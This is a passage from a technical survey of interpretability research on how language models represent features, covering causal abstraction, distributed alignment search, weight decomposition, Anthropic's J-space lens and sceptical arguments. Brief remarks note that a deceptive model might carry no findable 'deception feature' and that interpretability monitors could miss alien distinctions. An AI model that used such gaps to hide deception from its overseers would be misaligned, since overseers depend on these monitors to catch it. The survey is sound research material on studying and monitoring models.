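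Engels and colleagues agree with this reading. They call their circles linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. They describe the whole structure as a cone, since the radius of the circle grows with intensity. Gurnee and colleagues likewise treat a curved feature as the curve and all its enlarged and shrunken copies. Goodfire acknowledges that some definitions of "linear" allow curves, but uses the word for the narrower claim that each concept is one direction.

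The weekday experiments give some support to both of Olah's conditions. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week and replaced that day with each of the other six. Changing the excerpt mostly shifted all seven activations together and left their arrangement intact. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius, as expected if the context and the day combine largely by addition. When the day was less certain, its vector was shorter but had nearly the same angle.

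So the disagreement over whether a circle counts as a linear feature is only about the definition, since both sides can accept the same formula, plots and interventions. But the broader definition no longer guarantees that one vector is enough to change a concept, which was part of the appeal of directions. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, one vector moves Monday to Tuesday. Adding that vector to Thursday doesn't give Friday. It gives a point 1.76 from the centre, whose angle is about 18 degrees back towards Wednesday but still closest to Thursday's. "One day later" is therefore a rotation, and no single vector can represent it.

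## The view that features are the variables a computation uses

A network's activations can form a shape that has no obvious use, like GPT-2's circle of weekdays, so some researchers set a stricter condition for what counts as a feature. They hold that a subspace represents a variable only if swapping the subspace's contents changes the network's output as changing the variable would. The activations inside the subspace can form a line, a circle or a scattered cloud, as long as the subspace meets this condition.

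Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and others developed this idea into a theory called causal abstraction. It compares a network with a causal model, which is in effect a short program with named intermediate steps. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call the program an abstraction of the network if, for every input and intervention,

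$$\tau\big(\mathcal L_{I\leftarrow i}(x)\big)=\mathcal H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the program, $I\leftarrow i$ sets an internal part $I$ to the value $i$, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the program's. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the program. A network that gets every answer right can still fail this condition, because it may reach them by different steps than the program does.

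### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose a network has learned to output $a+b+c$, and a researcher suspects that it first computes $S=a+b$ and then adds $c$. An interchange intervention tests this with two inputs. The base input $(1,2,3)$ gives 6, and the source input $(4,6,5)$ gives 15. The researcher runs the base input but replaces the contents of one subspace with what the source input produced there. If the subspace holds $S$, the output should be $10+3=13$. It should be 9 if the subspace holds only $a$, 10 if it holds only $b$, 15 if it holds the full sum, and 6 if later layers ignore it.

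Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often the network gives the same answer as the program after such a swap, across many pairs of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that a score of 1 for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in both.

However, an output of 13 doesn't prove that the network has already added $a$ and $b$ by this layer. If the layer keeps the two numbers on separate axes and a later layer adds them, swapping the plane that contains both axes also gives 13. To rule this out, the researcher has to check whether the subspace contains a smaller one that holds $a$ alone.

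### Learning where to swap

Early work on causal abstraction swapped groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network for which this gives the wrong verdict. It computes "$p$ and $q$" from two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1=x_1\cos20^\circ-x_2\sin20^\circ,\qquad h_2=x_1\sin20^\circ+x_2\cos20^\circ,$$

and its answer is "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is above 1.8. It classifies all four inputs correctly.

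Let the base input be $(0,1)$ and the source $(1,1)$. Swapping $p$ in the program gives "true and true", which is true. Swapping the first neuron in the network changes $h_1$ to 0.60 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network outputs false. Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives $(0.60,\ 1.28)$. The sum is now 1.88, so the network outputs true. The program describes the network, although neither neuron corresponds to a variable.

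Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent:

1. The researcher writes down a program and chooses a variable, a layer and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. A rotation matrix $R$ gives the layer new coordinates, and the first $k$ of them form the candidate subspace.
3. The network processes a base and a source input, which produce activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. The intervention replaces the candidate's contents and rotates back:

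$$h'=R^\top\big[(I-P)\,R\,h_b+P\,R\,h_s\big],$$

where $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero.

4. The network finishes its run from $h'$. Training adjusts $R$ to make the program's answer after the same swap more probable, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how well the best rotation works.

When there are several variables, each gets its own orthogonal block of coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a version with a leftover block for activity that has no effect on behaviour. The original method requires researchers to try different values of $k$ by hand, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask.

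Geiger and colleagues first applied DAS to a small network that receives four objects and decides whether $(w=x)=(y=z)$. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious program computes the two equalities and then compares them. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for both equalities with an accuracy of 1.00, where chance is about 0.5. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. An alternative program, in which the layer passes on the identity of the first object, never scored above 0.55.

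The second network was BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace for whether the first word entails the second, again with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second rotation inside that subspace found a part that encoded the identity of a single word, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So the layer held the two words but not yet the relation between them, as in the example with $a$ and $b$ on separate axes. The same check on the equality network gave an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.51, so this network had computed the equalities.

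Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as reassurance that DAS can't build new behaviour from random structure. The rise in accuracy is still a concern, because it shows that in a large enough layer the search can partly succeed on a network that doesn't perform the task at all. Later work on illusory subspaces and unrestricted non-linear maps has made this concern more serious.

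### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone

A swap that changes a city's continent as intended may also change its language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that checks for such side effects. It covers five types of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with at least four attributes. A city's attributes are its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

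The test for a candidate "continent" subspace starts with the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the subspace's contents with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change to "Asia". The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute correctly, and the Iso score is the share that leave answers about the other attributes unchanged. The final score is the average of the two.

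Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B. The table shows the final scores in percent, first for entities and then for prompts that the methods had not seen in training.

| Method | What it learns from | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
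| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Correct answers after swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Correct answers after swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, for all attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The scores are less impressive than they look because an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%, with a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. The sparse autoencoder scores below that, the probe scores close to it, and only the methods trained on the results of swaps score clearly above it.

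Multi-task DAS also has an advantage over the others, because its training loss rewards changing one attribute while preserving the rest, which is what the benchmark measures. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 latents and an early design with an L1 penalty. A linear classifier then chose the latents for each attribute. Both unsupervised methods need this labelled step because their training gives them no information about attributes. The comparison is good evidence that latents aren't neatly sorted by attribute, but it doesn't show how well a larger, modern autoencoder would do.

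Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate with every supervised method. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. For the country subspace, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the attributes became more separate as the model processed the name.

The remaining entanglement may reflect a dependence between attributes rather than a failure of the method. For example, a country determines its continent. If the model works out the continent from the country, correctly swapping in a country on another continent should change both, but the Iso score would count the change in continent as an error. RAVEL measures whether attributes can vary independently, whereas causal abstraction also allows one variable to depend on another.

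### Splitting the space without a program

DAS can only test programs that someone has already thought of. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) try to find the variables from activations alone. They start from the fact that a variable has only one value at a time. If the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under". Superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, so it should occur mainly among the values of a single variable. Those values should share a subspace that is orthogonal to the subspaces of other variables.

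They first checked this in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, using 12 dimensions and 40 features. The features were in two groups of 20, with at most one active feature per group. After training, the directions within each group overlapped, but each was orthogonal to every direction in the other group.

Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into blocks. It then looks for the rotation that brings each activation close to its nearest neighbour within every block:

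$$\min_R\ \frac1N\sum_{s}\sum_{n}\operatorname{dist}\big(\hat h_n^{(s)},\ \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big)\quad\text{with } R^\top R=I,$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of activation $n$ in block $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour in that block.

A three-dimensional example shows why this might work. Suppose one variable has three values, each with its own direction in the horizontal plane, another variable uses the vertical axis, and both vary in strength. If a block contains the horizontal plane, its activations lie along three lines. If it combines one horizontal axis with the vertical one, it mixes the two variables, so its activations fill an area. With 10,000 random points, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.005 in a square of side 1, but only about 0.00015 along three lines of length 1.

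Information theory gives a rough interpretation of the same idea. The total correlation among blocks, which measures their dependence, is the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole space. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole space, so one that packs the points more tightly within blocks makes the blocks more independent. Huang and Hahn set the block sizes by starting with small, equal blocks and merging pairs that still share too much information.

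Huang and Hahn tested the method on GPT-2 Small, where earlier researchers had traced how the model performs two tasks. One is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The other is to choose an end year later than the start year. They took five pieces of information that the model uses in these tasks, such as the previous token, changed each one in the input, and copied the resulting activations back one block at a time.

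If a block holds the whole variable, it should account for nearly all of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 when one block accounts for nearly all of the effect. The average was 0.71 for their method, 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of sparse autoencoder latents, at most 0.38 for principal components and 0.21 for a random rotation. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory.

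Before any correction for block size or variance, though, the autoencoder clusters did better in two of the five tests. Huang and Hahn also used these tests to choose the best settings for their method, so its average probably somewhat overstates how well it works. Their inspection of individual blocks is still encouraging. For one occurrence of the word "a", four blocks in the same layer encoded the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. The first block encoded the current token whichever token it was.

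An experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model, used a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a prompt for the prize's field. The model can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from training. A block of 256 of the layer's 1,536 dimensions affected recall but not copying, while another block of 64 dimensions mainly affected copying. Nobody has traced the full mechanism in this model, so the blocks can't be checked against a known answer.

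The method also assumes that variables occupy orthogonal subspaces, and its blocks start at 32 dimensions. A variable with few values, such as sentiment, could need far fewer dimensions and end up sharing a block with another variable.

### Looking for the units in the weights

A network's weights determine how it computes its activations. In 2025, Braun and others proposed splitting the weights into components. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes the approach, the components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and only a few should be necessary for any given input.

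Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, most of the core team at Goodfire, applied a new version to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They write each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave over. Each piece reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can also act on features in superposition.

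An auxiliary network estimates how necessary each piece is for each token, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a mask $m_c$ that can have any value between $g_c$ and 1, so a piece with $g_c=1$ stays on and a piece with $g_c=0$ can be on, off or anything in between. The model's output should hardly change however the unnecessary pieces are masked, not just when all of them are off.

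The loss has five terms. The first two penalise changes in the model's output, one under random masks and the other under masks that an adversarial search chooses to change the output as much as possible. The third keeps the number of necessary pieces low, the fourth discourages pieces that are necessary on many inputs, and the fifth keeps $\Delta$ small.

Requiring every combination to work is meant to prevent feature splitting. Suppose the network has one mechanism for words that start with S. A bad decomposition could replace it with separate pieces for "short", "sun" and "sea", each strong enough to produce the whole effect alone, with only one counted as necessary at a time. This kind of splitting works in a sparse autoencoder because the unused latents stay off. Here the masks may turn the other pieces on, which makes the combined effect too large.

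The target model was small, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 were necessary per token. The number used stayed almost the same when the number available was varied from half to four times the original. By contrast, transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

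Many pieces also had recognisable roles. One in an attention layer was active on the word "it", and another on forms of "to be". Most attention pieces were spread over several heads, which supports the idea that heads are not the natural units either. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. The loss rose to 2.84 under random masks, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when the researchers kept only the necessary pieces or weighted the pieces by necessity. Losses in the higher range match those of a model given about 8 to 12% of the original training. Adversarial masks did worse, with a divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be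 desirable, but the pieces don't meet the ideal that any combination of unnecessary ones can be removed.

The weight decomposition gave better predictions than transcoders for the same number of active units when each method used its standard training objective. With matched objectives, it was no longer generally better, although it was less prone to overfit the particular objective.

### Concepts a model can put into words

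Interventions can also sort features by the kinds of computation that use them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic looked for internal representations of concepts that Claude could report in words, then tested whether Claude also used those representations in silent reasoning.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, it computes the matrix

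$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which describes how a small change to the activation at token $t$ affects the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$. The average is over token positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging is supposed to isolate a general readiness to say a word from the effects of one particular text. If $u_y$ is the output vector for token $y$, then $J_\ell^\top u_y$ is the direction that, on average, most increases that token's score. Each direction therefore comes with a word attached.

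There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors may span the whole activation space. The "J-space" is the set of points that a positive combination of a few such vectors (usually at most 25) can produce, so it is not a subspace in the ordinary sense. The nearest J-space point accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

In one test prompt, Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, Claude answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

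Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer, and that the "spider" vector's effect isn't due only to its already containing some of "8".

The researchers also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into a J-space part, with roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainder worked in only 6% of prompts, so most of the remainder's effect had apparently passed through the J-space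 in later layers.

A test with text in different languages separates information that a model contains from information it uses. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so its output alone would not have revealed which tasks depended on "Spanish" in the J-space.

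Line breaking, the task behind the curve of character counts, gave a related result. While Claude continued a wrapped passage, no counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When Claude was asked for the line's length, counts appeared, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can evidently keep a quantity in one form for a routine task and produce another form when it has to report or reason about that quantity.

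Anthropic also reports that when researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts but lost more complex reasoning abilities. The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's information becomes available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) corresponded with one of the researchers before commenting on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and say that the report changed partly in response to their questions. The experiments examine how the model uses information, and Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model, but all the figures above come from Anthropic's tests on its own models.

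Some of the evidence follows from the method. The lens selects directions for their effect on output, so we should expect them to affect a model's reports. The reasoning tests are more informative, but their swaps often fail. If "France" is available to many processes, replacing it with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps gave the intended answer, or 101 at double strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a form that the single-token vectors don't match.

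## The view that a clean decomposition may not exist

Competing accounts describe a representation as made of directions, curved shapes or causal variables, but all assume that it consists of parts that researchers could, in principle, find and list. Sceptics question that assumption. Most accept that probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders have found real structure, but doubt that it accounts for everything a network does.

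### Knowledge that no part of the system represents

Lewis Smith, the Google DeepMind interpretability researcher who separated the strong and weak versions of the linear representation hypothesis, bases his main argument on a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for that thing, as a spreadsheet cell can stand for a price, and tacitly if its behaviour fits the thing but no part stands for it.

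Every system needs some tacit knowledge. A chess program that keeps an internal copy of the board still has to find a legal move on that copy, which is the problem it started with. It could look up a stored rule for how knights move, but then something has to apply the rule. If applying each rule required another stored rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the machinery must act correctly without consulting one.

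Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may prefer a move only because a deep search found better positions after it. In a much simpler search, move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5 to the program, and move B allows two replies, which lead to positions worth 2 and 9. If the opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, so the program plays A. A human might explain this choice by saying that B leaves the queen exposed, but nothing in this search represents that reason.

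Goals can be tacit too. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they aimed to spread their genes, although they actually have many separate behaviours that together produce this result. If a language model deceived people through a similar collection of habits, it might have no deception feature for researchers to find.

Finding many features that are directions doesn't show how common tacit knowledge is. A feature can also explain less than it seems to. A researcher who finds that a model recognises Arabic with an "Arabic" feature still has to explain how the model computes that feature, which might depend on the alphabet alone or on grammar as well.

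The best reply to Smith is that tacit knowledge still depends on explicit steps. The chess search has no variable for the exposed queen, but it computes the values 3 and 2, and swapping them would change the move. An interchange intervention could find such variables. This reply supports the idea that computations have parts, but not the plan to make a model safe by listing its features, because someone could have the complete list of values and still not see why the program avoided B.

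Smith's argument is also hard to test, since a feature that doesn't exist looks the same as one that nobody has found. As counter-evidence, he asks for a mechanism that clearly does something useful but is hard to describe in terms of directions. He counts the circular representation of weekdays as evidence against one-dimensional features. But it can be described cleanly as a circle, so it doesn't show that some computation has no clean description. He also says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

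### Two networks that draw the same skull

A task may have a clean decomposition that training fails to find. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) raises this concern and compares networks that produce the same picture but arrived at it in different ways.

Each of their networks draws a single picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Recording one hidden neuron's activation at every pixel produces another picture, which shows everything that neuron does.

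The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered and combined the parents' networks, sometimes adding neurons or connections. The site set no target. The ancestors of one skull picture were symmetrical long before they looked like a face, and looked like a face before they looked like a skull.

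Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then gave a second network the same layout and random weights, and trained it by gradient descent on all 256 × 256 pixels until it drew what looked like the same skull. (Gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts on the original, more irregular wiring.)

In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the layers, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's hidden neurons showed an irregular patchwork, and the picture became symmetrical only at the output.

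Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning. They repeated the comparison with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side. In the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. They tried to choose examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set.

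They call the trained networks' representations fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity through several disconnected pieces, such as separate machinery for each side of a symmetrical face. It is entangled if properties that should be independent, such as the apple's size and stem, affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

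Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function $|x|$ to illustrate the idea. A network could compute it in either of these ways:

$$y = k\,\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\big),\qquad y = k_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+k_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

If all the weights are 1, the two networks produce identical outputs. Doubling $k$ makes both sides steeper and preserves the symmetry. Doubling $k_1$ makes only the right side steeper, because the network with two weights stores the slope twice. That network is fractured but not entangled, since each weight affects only one side.

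One objection is that the trained skull network's features might be orderly but rotated relative to the neuron axes. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted the principal components of each layer, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. These looked slightly tidier but still far less orderly than the evolved network. The researchers also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't favour the neuron axes, and the trained network still produced meaningless distortions.

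This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation. But a random direction would probably miss a few orderly directions, and principal components can't separate features in superposition.

### From one picture to a language model

Kumar and colleagues treat the picture as an analogy for everything a language model does, since it shows the network's output for every possible input. But the network is trained on only one skull, never shown with its mouth open, so nothing in its training data indicates that the mouth can vary separately. A language model, by contrast, is trained on text that combines many nouns with many adjectives. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and leave this to future work.

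Some evidence already suggests that varied data helps. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained transformers on five combined processes with ordinary gradient descent, and the transformers learned to track each process in its own subspace. Their data contained many combinations of the five processes, whereas the skull network had only one combination of mouth, eyes and outline to learn from.

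The evolved networks also had an advantage in the weight test. According to Lehman and Stanley, Picbreeder favours networks in which small changes produce varied pictures that people find appealing. Breeding therefore selected for something close to what the test measures, while gradient descent optimised only for matching the pixels. The comparison proves that two networks can behave identically and be organised very differently, but it is weak evidence about how often language models are badly organised.

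For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on the models' inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but with three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered 10 every time. They conclude that GPT-3 used different algorithms for the two sums. However, a single addition mechanism could also fail if it received the wrong numbers for the animals. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but as the skull shows, correct answers don't establish that a model uses one mechanism.

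Studies of internal mechanisms provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. They also cite an analysis of the Othello model that found many narrow rules, including one that applied only after a move to A4 when B4 and C4 were occupied. Yet linear probes recover the board state from this model's activations with 99% accuracy. A feature can have a clean direction even if the computation that produces it is a collection of special cases, as Smith's question about Arabic suggests.

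### Attempts to make gradient descent tidier

Some of the replies show that gradient descent doesn't always do as badly as it did on the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and trained most of the remaining weights from random starting values. Many of the hidden patterns became symmetrical. The team also developed a method for pruning a dense trained network. It finds pairs of neurons in the same layer with similar activity, removes one from each pair, and retrains what is left. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the surviving neurons had clearer patterns. Other pruning methods produced nothing comparable at the same size.

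To score a network, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights that passed. It peaked at a particular depth for each picture and was lower in both shallower and deeper networks. But a weight also passes if changing it has no visible effect, so the score measures robustness as well as organisation.

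*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with a vision-language model instead of human visitors. The resulting skull was much less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but no weight controlled a feature as neatly as the weight that controlled the mouth in the original. The paper also warns that the two skulls were different pictures, and that the comparison does not separate the effect of open-ended search from that of using evolution instead of gradient descent.

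Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead change the loss. A second network, an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, tries to compress and rebuild the main network's activity. The main network is trained on

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{rebuild}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss favours activity that the autoencoder can rebuild. On the butterfly, this could produce much more regular and symmetrical hidden patterns, although the results depended on the random seed and the networks drew the body slightly less accurately.

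Sheppard and colleagues measured a practical benefit by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. Such models often memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With weight decay, a standard method that keeps weights small, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The best version of the added loss cut this to 8,000. But in two of the four setups, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also cut it to 33,000 and 41,000. Part of the benefit may come from forcing activity into few dimensions rather than from learning what regular activity looks like.

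Lehman and Stanley tested whether a network's organisation affects how much it forgets. They repeatedly trained networks towards a changed pattern on part of the input range, then back to the original. Unified networks forgot substantially less on the untouched part of the range, provided that the change fitted their structure and wasn't too large. This kind of forgetting requires entanglement. In the $|x|$ example, training only on positive numbers never changes $k_2$, so even the fractured network would keep its outputs for negative numbers.

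### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat h$ never matches the activation $h$ exactly, and the error $e = h-\hat h$ could contain whatever sparse directions don't describe. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of this error and more than 90% of the variation in its length.

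Features missing from the dictionary would produce predictable error. If feature $i$ is missing, it contributes $x_i w_i$ to the error. A matrix can recover this by reading the feature with its probe vector $p_i$ and writing it back with its representation vector:

$$e \approx \Big(\sum_{i\ \text{missing}} w_i\,p_i^\top\Big)h.$$

The unpredictable part probably has a different source. Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder introduces some of it, for example when latents fire at the wrong strength. The small dictionary of three overlapping directions made a similar error when it activated latents for absent features.

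This helps explain why a larger dictionary isn't enough. It can add missing features, but the encoder still has to select a few latents from many similar ones and can get their values wrong. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. The unpredictable part of the reconstruction error also contained fewer features that the dictionary had yet to learn than the predictable part did, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. When reconstructions replaced the original activations, the unpredictable part still caused a proportionate share of the damage to the model's performance.

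Engels and colleagues tried a better search through the same dictionary, and it reduced the unpredictable error only very slightly, which suggests that poor choices by the encoder aren't the main problem. Using reconstructions from earlier layers reduced the error more, which suggests that some of it follows from information that autoencoders had already captured in those layers. The error shows that current dictionaries are incomplete, but the missing part may still be decomposable, since an imperfect autoencoder would leave an error even if every feature were a direction.

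### Why Google DeepMind reduced its work on autoencoders

Missing information matters if a task depends on it. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, especially in kinds of prompt that didn't appear in the training data. If a few latents captured the model's own concept of harmful intent, a detector built from them might generalise better than an ordinary probe, which can pick up accidental properties of its training examples.

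The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompt, while the best single latent did much worse. A detector that used about 20 latents worked well on prompts similar to the training data but did clearly worse on new kinds. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructions also generalised worse than one on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool.

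Defenders of autoencoders can reply that the test favored the probe, which was trained on labels for the exact concept being tested. The test didn't cover discovery, and Smith himself considers autoencoders more useful for exploration than for finding a model's true variables. The result also supports the view that features are directions, because a single direction could detect harmful intent almost perfectly.

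*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's next research programme. It argues that researchers should start from a specific safety problem rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks. They should then choose a task on which they can measure progress and try simple methods before complicated ones. This approach doesn't require a complete decomposition to exist. But measurable tasks can cover only problems that someone has already thought of, and a complete decomposition was attractive partly because it might reveal others.

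### Concepts that humans may not have

Even a complete decomposition might be impossible to label. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that language models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call the internal structures for these distinctions xeno-representations. Most interpretability methods start with a human concept such as truth or refusal, so they are good at finding where human and model concepts overlap but reveal little about model concepts outside that overlap.

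They argue formally that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions. Real networks have finitely many states, but even a small example has far more properties than short descriptions. Ten units that are each on or off have $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states. A property can be any subset of these states, so there are $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about $10^{74}$ texts of 50 characters, so almost all of the properties have no description that short.

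However, training favours properties that help to predict human-written text, rather than choosing at random, and such properties are more likely than average to match human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the counting argument can't settle whether trained models use xeno-representations, and treat this as an empirical question.

They also separate identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers could locate a representation, measure when it occurs and change it to see what happens without being able to say what it means. So the argument casts more doubt on the labels than on the decomposition. The argument would still matter for safety, because a monitor that searches for deception or harmful intent could miss a dangerous distinction that fits neither term.

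A representation that seems alien may only be unfamiliar. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can learn the distinction. Similarly, while Claude was wrapping text, its character counts didn't appear in the J-space, yet researchers could describe them easily once they had found the curve that represents them.

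## Can directions describe curved shapes?

A circle can count as a linear feature under the broader definition, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary contains only single directions. Such a dictionary might lose curved shapes, or it might spread each one over many latents, so that a researcher who looks at latents one at a time never notices it. Bhalla and colleagues worked out what these outcomes would look like and tested which occurs in a language model.

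### Adding up shapes

They start from a simple description of activations, which they call an additive mixture of manifolds. Each concept that is present contributes one point from its own shape, and the activation is the sum of these points:

$$h=\sum_{i\in S} m_i,\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i,$$

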